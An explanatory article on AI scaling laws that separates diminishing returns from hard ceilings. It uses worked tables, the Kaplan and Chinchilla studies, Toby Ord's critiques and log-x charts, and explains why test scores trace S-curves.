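# Diminishing returns and hard walls in AI scaling

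## Scaling laws and the two claims that get confused

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means improving models by training larger networks on more data with more computation. Since 2020, researchers have described the resulting gains with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of many training runs. They relate the resources a developer puts into a model to how well it performs. Each further unit of computation brings a smaller improvement than the one before, and people have argued for years about what that means for the future of the technology. Much of the argument confuses these diminishing returns with the claim that improvement is coming to an end.

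Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, complained about this confusion on the company's podcast in December 2025. The host, the mathematician Hannah Fry, reminded him that a year earlier many people were saying that scaling would hit a wall as developers ran out of data. Yet the company's new model, Gemini 3, was leading on a range of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Hassabis replied that his company had never really seen a wall, though there might be diminishing returns. He added that when he says this, people hear that there are no returns, because they think progress must be either exponential or asymptotic, meaning that it flattens out towards a limit. He thinks there is "a lot of room between those two regimes", and that AI is somewhere between the two.

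The complaint is fair, but "exponential" here refers to improvement across successive releases. Hassabis was saying that a few years ago a new model might have doubled performance on every benchmark, and now it does not. He made the same point to Harry Stebbings in Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*, saying that the early jumps had to slow down at some point but that scaling still brings great returns. A scaling law describes improvement per unit of computation, which can look very different from improvement per release if each release uses far more computation than the last. Hassabis was also an interested party, and his remark that the gains are "well worth the investment" is a judgement about value for money that a scaling curve alone can't establish.

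Hassabis had once described the debate in starker terms, in the January 2025 Semafor interview *Demis Hassabis on what's next after his Nobel Prize*. He said the whole question was whether AI was still on an exponential or on a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential until about its middle and then levels off. Those two options leave out a curve that rises forever but gets less and less steep.

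### Compute, data, parameters and loss

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training adjusts the network's numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Developers first split the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes about six operations per parameter for every token. Two of the six run the model on the token, and the other four compute how to adjust the parameters. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A model half the size could train on twice as many tokens with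 the same compute. Compute alone therefore doesn't determine how good a model will be, because the developer also chooses how to split it between model size and training data.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over the whole text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that assigned them all equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8. A loss of zero would require perfect prediction, which is impossible because the preceding text does not always determine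 the next word.

Compute budgets vary so widely that charts with linear axes are of little use. On a one-metre axis from zero to 10²⁴ FLOP, a training run of 10²¹ FLOP sits one millimetre from the left edge, and every smaller run falls within that millimetre. A logarithmic axis solves this problem by making equal distances represent equal multiplications. If the metre runs from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁴ FLOP, each sixth of it represents a tenfold increase, and the 10²¹ FLOP run sits in the middle.

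Equal distances on a logarithmic axis don't represent equal amounts of computation. The step from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ is as wide as the step from 10²³ to 10²⁴, though the later step adds 100,000 times as much computation. A line that falls steadily across such a chart therefore shows diminishing returns, even though it can look like steady value for money.

### What the two founding studies did

To learn what the loss depends on, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and the position of each token. The training text came from WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had rated well enough to be included. It held about 23 billion tokens, but some runs used as few as 22 million.

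To isolate the effect of model size, they trained models of many sizes on the full dataset until the loss had nearly stopped falling. To isolate the effect of data, they trained models of one size on different amounts of the text, ending each run once the loss on unseen text stopped falling. For compute, they compared runs across model sizes and found the lowest loss reached at each compute budget.

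In all three cases the loss followed a power law, meaning that multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. For instance, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The relation held over a millionfold range of model size and a hundred-millionfold range of compute, but only a little over a hundredfold range of data. The shape of the network, such as whether it was deep and narrow or shallow and wide, mattered much less.

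In the paper that started the field, Kaplan and colleagues already reported small gains per doubling and saw no deviation from the trend at the upper end of their range. They added that the curve must flatten eventually, because natural text is never wholly predictable.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) uses the phrase "diminishing returns" more narrowly than economists do. It applies the phrase to cases where a developer enlarges the model without adding data, or adds data without enlarging the model. The loss then stops improving much, however far the growing input goes, because the fixed input becomes a bottleneck. In the ordinary economic sense, returns also diminish on the smooth part of the curve, where model and data grow together. A reader who learned the phrase from this paper could understandably take it to mean a ceiling.

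Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) examined how to split a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers had largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both had trained on about 300 billion tokens.

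Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of various sizes on each. Plotted against model size, the loss formed a valley, with the best size at the bottom.
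- They fitted a single formula to all the final losses. It adds together a constant, a term that shrinks as parameters grow and a term that shrinks as tokens grow. The constant is the formula's estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited resources.

All three methods led to roughly the same conclusion, that model size and training data should grow in about equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the model should be about three times as large and trained on about three times as much text.

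To test this, they trained Chinchilla, the model that gave the study its nickname. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its compute budget was the same as Gopher's, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 200 times the largest of the nine budgets in the valley experiment. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher across a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher. This is good evidence about how to split compute between parameters and tokens at a scale well beyond the smaller runs. It is weaker evidence for the exact shape of the loss curve, since one large model adds only one point to it.

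Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier study's error partly to its training schedule. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model's parameters as training goes on, and results are best when this reduction ends at about the same time as the training data. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run, so a model judged partway through looked worse than it would have at the end of a shorter schedule. This made training on less data seem less effective than it was and distorted the estimate of how fast data should grow. Many of the earlier study's models were also small, with under 100 million parameters, while most of the later study's had over 500 million. Hoffmann and colleagues found a slight curve in the relation between compute and loss, so a straight line fitted to small models could mispredict the loss of large ones.

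The correction matters for arguments about walls. A developer in 2021 who enlarged the model but still trained it on 300 billion tokens was using the extra compute inefficiently, and might well have concluded that scaling was running out. Much of the problem was that the training data hadn't grown with the model.

The law's basic form has changed little since then. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) states it in terms of excess loss, the part of the loss above the floor that would remain even with unlimited resources. Each tenfold increase in a resource cuts excess loss by the same proportion, so marginal gains decline with scale. The paper adds that the rule covers a middle range and that its numbers describe the family of models measured, so it may not carry over to a new kind of data or a new way of training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhilin Zhao, 2026) similarly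 notes that a scaling law may summarise results without fully explaining their causes. A good fit to past models therefore gives some reason to expect the next model to follow the law, but does not guarantee it.

### Two claims about one curve

With these pieces in place it is possible to put the two claims properly.

1. **Diminishing returns:** each added unit of compute improves the model by less than the unit before it, though the total still rises.
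2. **A ceiling or a break:** either there is a level of performance that no amount of compute can pass, or results have departed for good from the law that fitted earlier models.

People use "wall" to mean a ceiling, a break, a shortage of some input such as data, or a cost that nobody is willing to pay. These are different predictions, and each needs different evidence. Diminishing returns are already visible in completed runs. A ceiling is a claim about runs that nobody has done yet, and identifying a break requires comparing new results with an older forecast.

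To see how much the claims differ, suppose two developers each train four models and score them on a test with no maximum score.

| Compute (units) | Developer A's score | A's points per added unit | Developer B's score | B's points per added unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | 10 | |
| 4 | 20 | 3.33 | 20 | 3.33 |
| 16 | 40 | 1.67 | 25 | 0.42 |
| 64 | 80 | 0.83 | 27.5 | 0.05 |

Developer A has diminishing returns at every step. The first ten points took one unit of compute, and by the last step each additional unit adds less than one point. But there is no ceiling. The score doubles whenever compute quadruples, and if that pattern continues, A can reach any score with enough compute. A score of 1,000 would take 10,000 units. There is also no break, since each model's score fits the trend set by the earlier ones.

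Developer B also has diminishing returns, but B does have a ceiling. Each quadrupling of compute adds half as many points as the last, so if this pattern continues, the score approaches 30 and never passes it. Someone who reports only that returns are falling could be describing either developer. The two differ in how fast their returns fall, but their records are identical through the first two models.

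A's returns are diminishing even though its score keeps doubling, because the first doubling took 3 more units of compute and the latest took 48. Someone who looked only at the doublings in the table could make the opposite mistake and conclude that returns are holding up. The pattern would break only if a model trained with 256 units scored, say, 100 instead of the expected 160, and later models also fell short of the old pattern, though the score would still have gone up.

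## Diminishing returns in a power law

People use "returns" for three different quantities. The gain per added unit, which economists call the marginal return, is the improvement from one more unit of compute at the current scale. The gain per step is the improvement from multiplying compute by a fixed factor, such as two or ten. The total gain is all the improvement since the starting point. Over developer A's three quadruplings of compute, the gain per added unit kept falling, the gain per quadrupling rose from 10 points to 40, and the total gain reached 70 points.

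Diminishing returns concern only the gain per added unit. The gain per step can meanwhile rise, hold steady or fall.

When returns are falling, another unit still helps, even if the gain has shrunk by 99%. When returns are zero, another unit adds nothing, and when they are negative, it does harm. Negative returns do occur in training. If a developer trains a large model on the same small dataset again and again, the model starts to memorise the examples, and its loss on unseen text rises. Kaplan and colleagues ended their limited-data runs early for this reason.

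### The formula

Write C for training compute and L(C) for the loss a developer reaches with it. The usual scaling law is then

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

E is the floor and A·C^(−α) is the excess loss. A is the excess loss at one unit of compute, and the positive exponent α determines how fast the excess shrinks as compute grows.

The derivative gives the effect of a small amount of extra compute:

dL/dC = −α·A·C^(−α−1)

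The minus sign means that the loss falls as compute grows, so extra compute always helps. The gain per added unit is αA divided by C^(α+1), which shrinks as C grows. This expression doesn't contain the floor, E, so two laws with the same A and α but different floors have the same gain per added unit at every scale. We therefore can't infer the floor from how the gain shrinks.

Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−α), regardless of the starting amount. Zhao and Ren calculate from this that halving the excess loss requires 2^(1/α) times as much compute.

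A power law has diminishing returns from the first unit of compute, whatever the value of α and however large C already is. Near the end of their paper, Kaplan and colleagues say that the trends show diminishing returns with scale because they are power laws, using "diminishing returns" in the economists' sense. Anyone who accepted the law in 2020 expected each new unit of compute to help less than the one before, so a developer who observes this now has learned nothing about whether the law still holds. If a tenfold increase in compute began to remove a smaller share of the excess loss than earlier tenfold increases did, that would suggest the law no longer holds.

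How quickly returns fall is a poor guide to how good the scaling is. Suppose two power laws have no floor and a loss of 1 at one unit of compute, but one has an exponent of α = 1 and the other has α = 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute divides the gain per added unit by 10^(α+1), which is 100 when α = 1 and about 11 when α = 0.05. But going from one unit of compute to ten cuts the loss by 90% when α = 1 and by only 11% when α = 0.05. Returns fall faster when α = 1 because most of the possible gain has already been made.

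### An example with an exponent of 0.05

An exponent of 0.05 is realistic because Kaplan and colleagues found that value when they fitted loss against compute, using a formula with no floor. With a loss of 1 at one unit of compute, this exponent gives the following results.

| Compute (units) | Loss | Cut from this tenfold step | Cut as a share of the previous loss | Cut per added unit | Total cut |
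|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | | | | |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.109 | 10.9% | 0.0121 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.097 | 10.9% | 0.00108 | 0.206 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.086 | 10.9% | 0.000096 | 0.292 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.077 | 10.9% | 0.0000086 | 0.369 |

Between the first tenfold step and the last, the cut in loss per added unit falls by more than 99.9%. The absolute cut per step shrinks from 0.109 to 0.077, because each step removes the same 10.9% from a smaller loss. A report could therefore describe scaling under the same power law as collapsing, slowing gently or perfectly steady, depending on whether it uses the cut per unit, the absolute cut per step or the percentage cut per step.

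Under this power law, doubling the compute cuts the loss by only about 3.4%. Each halving of the loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute as before (2^20 = 1,048,576).

### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord built an argument on that number in *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay that the research organisation Forethought released in January 2025. He starts from Kaplan and colleagues' chart of loss against compute, which has logarithmic scales on both axes. Ord points out that the line falls steeply from one corner of the chart to the other only because the axes were cropped and stretched to fit the data, so its slope on the page carries no information. If a factor of ten took up the same length on both axes, the line would drop one centimetre for every twenty it went across.

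Ord reads from the graph's axes that the loss halves, from 6 to 3, as compute rises a millionfold, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) The fitted formula gives nearly the same losses at those two points, 5.95 and 2.98.

He then defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so that halving the loss counts as doubling the accuracy. On this definition, accuracy grows as the 20th root of compute, which means the compute required grows as the 20th power of the accuracy wanted. The power is 11 for training data and 13 for parameters. Computer scientists often treat a problem as tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, but Ord notes that the powers they meet in practice are rarely higher than 3, and a problem whose resource needs grew as the 20th power would rarely count as tractable.

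On his account, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given loss by a constant factor but don't change the steep relation between compute and quality. In the formula, they lower A and leave α unchanged.

Ord describes the scaling laws as proof of "poor but predictable scaling". He acknowledges that scaling worked, in that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each perceptibly better than the model before. By his figures, each also used about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor. With an exponent of 0.05, a seventyfold increase cuts the loss by about 19%. Ord argues that people in any other field would expect a perceptible improvement from 70 times the resources, and would worry about an approach that kept needing such increases. He thinks the scaling laws impressed the field's leaders because there was so much room to spend more, and because the eventual benefits might be worth the cost.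 He also accepts that financial returns could grow much faster than the technical measures do.

Toby Ord's essay describes returns that are poor but predictable, and the predictability matters as much as the poor returns. It contains no ceiling or break. The closest it comes to a wall is a cost that developers can no longer pay, or a shortage of power, chips or data. Readers can miss this, as when the LessWrong post *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series* summarises the essay as arguing that progress will "hit a wall fairly quickly" unless models speed up AI research or someone finds a new way to scale.

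Ord's later view is fairly close to the post's. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he wrote that gains which depend on exponentially growing inputs cannot go on forever, and that he thought adding more chips was becoming less effective as a strategy for pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. But he added that this could happen even if the official scaling laws continued to hold, and that he was generally neutral on whether they would. Ord is therefore predicting that inputs will grow more slowly or become unaffordable, and showing that the law still fits would not refute him.

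### What depends on choosing 1/loss

On Kaplan and colleagues' fitted curve, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. That result doesn't depend on Ord's discussion of accuracy, but the 20th-power figure does.

Accuracy could instead be defined as the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Its geometric mean is e^(−L), which is about 0.25% at a loss of 6 and about 5% at a loss of 3. By this definition, the same millionfold increase in compute multiplies accuracy by 20 instead of 2, and compute grows as roughly the 4.6th power of accuracy over that range. Neither definition is the correct one, and one can get almost any power for the same models by choosing a suitable measure.

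This weakens the comparison with computer science, where the other quantity in the relation is usually the size of the problem. Problem size has a natural unit, so a list of 2,000 names is twice as long as a list of 1,000. But a model with a loss of 3 is not obviously twice as accurate as one with a loss of 6.

A second problem with 1/loss is that the loss includes the unpredictability of the text itself. In a thought experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, appending random tokens to every passage raises every model's loss by the same amount and lowers 1/loss, though no model has got any worse. They suggest that the distance from this noise floor would be a more meaningful measure of performance, and that even a small decrease in that distance could represent a large improvement in quality.

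Researchers get much larger exponents when they measure only the excess loss above a floor. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, calculate that excess loss falls as C^(−0.155) under the formula fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues, or as C^(−0.178) with constants from a later refit. Halving the excess loss then takes about 88 or 49 times the compute, respectively, whereas halving the whole loss under Kaplan and colleagues' law takes a millionfold increase.

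Most of the gap between 0.05 and 0.178 reflects differences in method rather than a dispute about the facts. Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from the later refit, using model sizes that matched the earlier study. They counted compute as that study had, leaving out the parameters that encode vocabulary and position, and then fitted a power law with no floor. The exponent was 0.069, or 0.066 with the original constants. Kaplan and colleagues had reported 0.057 for the comparable trend. Their 0.050 comes from a version adjusted for how efficiently each run used its compute. A power law with a small exponent and no floor can therefore nearly match one with a large exponent and a floor over the range both studies covered.

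In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found a similar effect in six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving the floor out of the fit nearly halved the exponent for model size and raised the squared error almost tenfold.

The choice of formula doesn't change the losses the models reach, and halving the reducible loss still takes 49 times the compute, so Ord's word "poor" is still fair in that sense. But his exponent of 20 combines a fit without a floor with one way of defining accuracy, so it should not be quoted as a fact about intelligence, or even about language models in general.

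### The bend in Chinchilla's curve

Ord also discusses a chart from Hoffmann and colleagues that shows the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, again with logarithmic scales on both axes. A power law with no floor would be a straight line on this chart, but the curve flattens to the right. Ord concludes that it is not a power law and that the resources required grow faster than any fixed power of quality, "meaning even worse scaling".

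A floor alone would produce this kind of bend. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, excess loss would follow a straight line, but the slope of the total loss curve is −α multiplied by the share of the loss that is excess. The slope is therefore close to −α far above the floor, where almost all of the loss is excess, and close to zero near the floor. As *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) notes, a straight line is only an approximation that holds far above the floor.

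How much bend should one expect? The later refit gives an answer. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of Hoffmann and colleagues' results from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart. They set aside five outliers and fitted the same formula to the rest. Their floor was 1.82, where the original fit had 1.69. If a developer splits each compute budget in the best way, their formula implies these losses:

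| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Cut in loss from this tenfold step | Excess loss | Cut in excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.93 | | 1.11 | |
| 10²⁰ | 2.55 | 12.8% | 0.74 | 33.7% |
| 10²¹ | 2.31 | 9.7% | 0.49 | 33.7% |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 7.1% | 0.32 | 33.7% |

The percentage reduction in the loss shrinks by nearly half over this range, even though the excess loss follows an exact power law throughout. The formula therefore predicts a visible bend. Chinchilla's curve would have to bend more than this to be evidence of returns diminishing faster than a power law.

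There isn't much sign that it does. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the gaps between their formula and the recovered data cluster tightly around zero. The formula fitted badly only for the five outliers, which had trained on very little text for their size. Losses read from colours are accurate only to about 0.01, but that error is small compared with the steps in the table.

Some evidence does point to extra curvature. Hoffmann and colleagues thought the best model size might also bend as compute grew, falling below a straight-line prediction at large budgets. A floor can't explain that, since adding the same constant to every loss doesn't change the best size. They gave this curvature as the reason their third method, the fitted formula, recommended smaller models than the other two. But Besiroglu and colleagues traced that disagreement to the fitting software, which had stopped before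 it found the best values. With the fit corrected, the three methods agree.

Barkeshli and colleagues found that the single formula fits the Chinchilla data noticeably worse than separate curves for each model size, which had about a sixth of the squared error. The separate curves have an advantage in that comparison because they have many more adjustable numbers, and each is also a power law plus a floor. Using a more flexible method to estimate the overall relation between compute and loss, they got an exponent of 0.16 for the excess loss, close to 0.178. The formula is evidently not exact, but as far as these data can show, a floor is enough to explain the bend that Ord saw.

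His conclusion is still literally true of 1/loss. With a floor of 1.82, 1/loss can never exceed 0.55, and the compute needed to approach that value grows without limit. Under this law, no amount of compute would reduce the loss from 3 to 1.5. But this limit follows from having a floor and measuring by 1/loss, and doesn't mean that the part of the loss that compute can remove has stopped falling as a power law.

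A formula with a floor can also fit well without the floor being real. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports the same kind of bend in models that forecast motion, and adding a constant to the power law captured it. The paper leaves open whether the constant reflects true unpredictability in the data or is an artefact of something else.

### Whether the total gain has a limit

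When returns diminish, the total gain may or may not have a limit, as with developers A and B. If units of compute add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total approaches 1 but never passes it. If they add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any number, though it takes 12,367 units to pass 10.

If the gain per added unit of compute shrinks in proportion to 1/C^p, the total gain is bounded when p is greater than 1 and unbounded when p is 1 or less. In the example with α = 0.05 and no floor, whether the total is bounded depends on the measure. Measured by loss, the gain per unit shrinks as 1/C^1.05, and the total gain can't exceed 1 because the loss starts at 1 and can't go below zero. Measured by Ord's accuracy, 1/loss, the gain per unit shrinks as 1/C^0.95, and the total grows without limit. The models and compute are the same in both cases, and returns diminish from the first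 unit on either measure.

Even where the loss has a lower limit, a developer may never get close enough for it to matter. In this example, a developer needs about a million units of compute to get half of the greatest possible reduction in loss, and 10²⁰ units to get 90% of it. The developer would run out of money or chips long before reaching 90%.

When p is exactly 1, each tenfold step adds the same amount to the total. These returns are logarithmic, and the total grows without limit.

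## Logarithmic returns and charts with a logarithmic compute axis

Logarithmic returns, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to performance, follow a simple formula:

P = a + b·log C

Under logarithmic returns, P = a + b log₁₀ C, where P is performance, C is compute, a is the performance at one unit of compute, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. If b is 5 points, going from 1 unit of compute to 10 adds 5 points, and so does going from 1 million to 10 million. Under a power law, by contrast, each tenfold increase cuts the loss by less than the one before. Solving for compute gives C = 10^((P − a)/b), so compute has to grow exponentially for performance to rise by equal amounts.

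Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of the logarithmic view in his February 2025 blog post *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", chiefly training compute, data and inference compute (the computation used to run a finished model). He added that one can apparently spend any amount of money and keep getting predictable gains, and that the scaling laws that predict these gains are accurate over many orders of magnitude.

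Altman therefore accepted diminishing returns but denied a ceiling. He also thought steady gains in intelligence would be valuable enough to justify the growing expense. The best-known scaling laws, however, relate compute to loss rather than intelligence, and they are power laws, often with a floor. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so his statement is closer to a rule of thumb than a fitted law.

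### Why a small exponent looks like a logarithm

There is a mathematical reason why people confuse the two laws. The power law C^(−α) can also be written as e^(−α·ln C), where ln is the natural logarithm. For small x, e^(−x) is close to 1 − x, so while α·ln C is small, the power law is close to 1 − α·ln C. That is a logarithmic law. Here is how the two compare when α = 0.05, with no floor:

| Increase in compute | Cut in loss under the power law | Cut in loss under the straight-line approximation |
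|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| 100 times | 20.6% | 23.0% |
| 10,000 times | 36.9% | 46.1% |
| 1,000,000 times | 49.9% | 69.1% |
| 1,000,000,000 times | 64.5% | 103.6% |

The last figure is impossible because it would make the loss negative. But the two laws differ by only 2.4 percentage points over a hundredfold range.

In practice the gap is even harder to see, because researchers fit their lines to the data. A straight line drawn through the power law's values at 1 and 100 units of compute gives a loss of 0.897 at 10 units, where the power law gives 0.891. Ordinary variation between training runs could hide that gap, which is less than 1%. At a million units, however, the line gives 0.383 and the power law gives 0.501.

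Data that span only two or three orders of magnitude therefore often can't show which law holds, or whether the gains have a limit. The laws diverge sooner when the exponent is larger. With α = 0.178, which Pearce and Song calculated for excess loss, a hundredfold increase in compute removes 56% of the excess loss, while the straight-line approximation gives 82%.

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that has a model attempt problems and makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on maths problems and another on maths and coding problems. They fitted two curves to the test scores from the first 200 steps: a logarithmic law and an S-curve that levels off. Both fitted very well and were often nearly indistinguishable. The team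 then continued both runs to step 350, taking the compute to nearly twice the fitted range. The maths-only run stayed closer to the logarithmic law. The other run levelled off, and the logarithmic law increasingly overpredicted its scores.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with a power law in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems for 100,000 GPU-hours, and its success rate levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours predicted that the success rate would eventually reach 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the prediction to 74%. An S-curve predicted 64.5% from either starting point.

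### What a logarithmic axis does to cost

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Toby Ord explained how easily people misread such results. When a chart's horizontal axis is logarithmic, a straight line means that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Ord called these log-x charts and argued that they make the scaling look more impressive than it is. Charts more often have a logarithmic vertical axis, which has the opposite effect. The familiar plot of Moore's law, for example, shows exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip as a straight line, which makes the growth look less dramatic than it is.

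By his account, the trend for charts with a logarithmic compute axis began with one in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The chart has two panels showing o1's accuracy on AIME, a maths exam for strong American high-school students. In one, accuracy rises with the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and in the other, with the compute spent on thinking about each answer. The points in both panels lie close to a straight line. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI left the numbers off them.

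Ord read the inference panel as a rise from roughly 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase in compute, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. If compute started at 1 unit, the first 30 points took 9 more units and the next 30 took 90. On a chart with a linear compute axis, the curve would rise steeply at the left edge and then flatten sharply.

Ord gave a second example in which people misjudged the pace of progress because of the axis. When OpenAI presented o3, the successor to o1, the model scored up to 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which o1 had reached 32%. But the high-compute version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much inference compute as the low-compute version of o1. It cost about $3,000 per task, for puzzles that an untrained person would solve for $3. Ord estimated that the cost of a given result falls about fourfold a year, so this performance would take about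 five years to become economical. In his view, people had mistaken a preview of what would be affordable in 2030 for three months of progress.

Ord wrote that an exponential rise in compute is characteristic of brute force, and that computer scientists often take it as a sign that a problem is intractable. He concluded only that a log-x chart couldn't rule out brute force in o1. For comparison, he used *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a study of brute force in which models attempted each problem up to 10,000 times. It measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250, a gain of about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in attempts. On Ord's reading, most of the study's coverage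 curves were also fairly straight on a log-x chart between about 20% and 80% coverage.

As with Ord's 20th-power figure, the comparison with computer science is weaker than it sounds, because problems in computer science can grow without limit, while a test score cannot exceed 100%. If raising a score from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the compute, that increase covers most of the test, and it may or may not be worthwhile. Ord's warning is stronger if each harder test in a series requires another hundredfold increase.

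He suggested looking for either a steeper slope or a higher plateau on a log-x chart. A curve that only shifts left shows that the compute required has fallen by a constant factor. His example of a steeper slope is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip moves that can't affect its choice. The compute required still grows exponentially, but the exponent is half as large, which doubles the slope.

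### "Log-linear" and "linear-log"

According to Ord, a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis is technically called linear-log, and one with a logarithmic vertical axis is called log-linear. Many AI researchers, however, use "log-linear" when the horizontal axis is logarithmic. Brown and colleagues describe coverage as growing nearly log-linearly with the number of attempts, and Cheng and colleagues call the formula a + b·log C the log-linear law. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports "log-linear growth" in the model's success rate during reinforcement learning, and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a training method built for "sustained log-linear climbs". Some researchers also use the term for a power law, which is a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic.

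"Log-linear" can mean exponential growth, logarithmic growth or a power law, depending on which axes are logarithmic. A reader who knows the term from charts of Moore's law could take a report of log-linear gains to mean that performance is growing exponentially, when in fact compute has to grow exponentially for performance to rise steadily.

The term can also be applied loosely to curves that are roughly logarithmic over only part of their range. Brown and colleagues fitted their curves with a formula in which the logarithm of coverage is a power law in the number of attempts, so coverage approaches 100% and never passes it. "Nearly log-linear" describes the middle of such a curve.

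### Why test scores trace an S-curve

A test score can follow a logarithmic law only over a limited range of compute, because a logarithm has no upper or lower limit and the score must stay between 0% and 100%. Scores plotted against the logarithm of compute usually form an S-curve, which is flat near the bottom and top and nearly straight in the middle.

Repeated sampling shows how this shape arises. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a hard problem, raising that chance from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts, however small p is. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed on 128 maths problems that the failure rate for each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, much faster than a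 power law. The score for the whole set improves far more slowly because it averages over problems of very different difficulty.

Consider a test of four problems that a model solves on one attempt in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 respectively.

| Attempts | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Average score | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.8% | |
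| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 18.9% | 16.2 points |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43.5% | 24.5 points |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68.2% | 24.7 points |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 90.8% | 22.6 points |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.2 points |

Over three consecutive tenfold steps, the average gains between 22 and 25 points per step, which would look like a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis. This happens because the problems' difficulties are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold step brings one more problem within reach. A test with wider gaps between its problems would give a gentler slope for the same model. The gains shrink at the end because the test has no harder problems left. A fifth problem that the model solves once in 100,000 attempts would have extended the line.

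The plateau at the top is therefore caused by the test. In Brown and colleagues' repeated-sampling experiments, the larger of two Llama models fell short of full coverage on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, because the answer key for one problem was wrong, so more compute could not have raised its score further.

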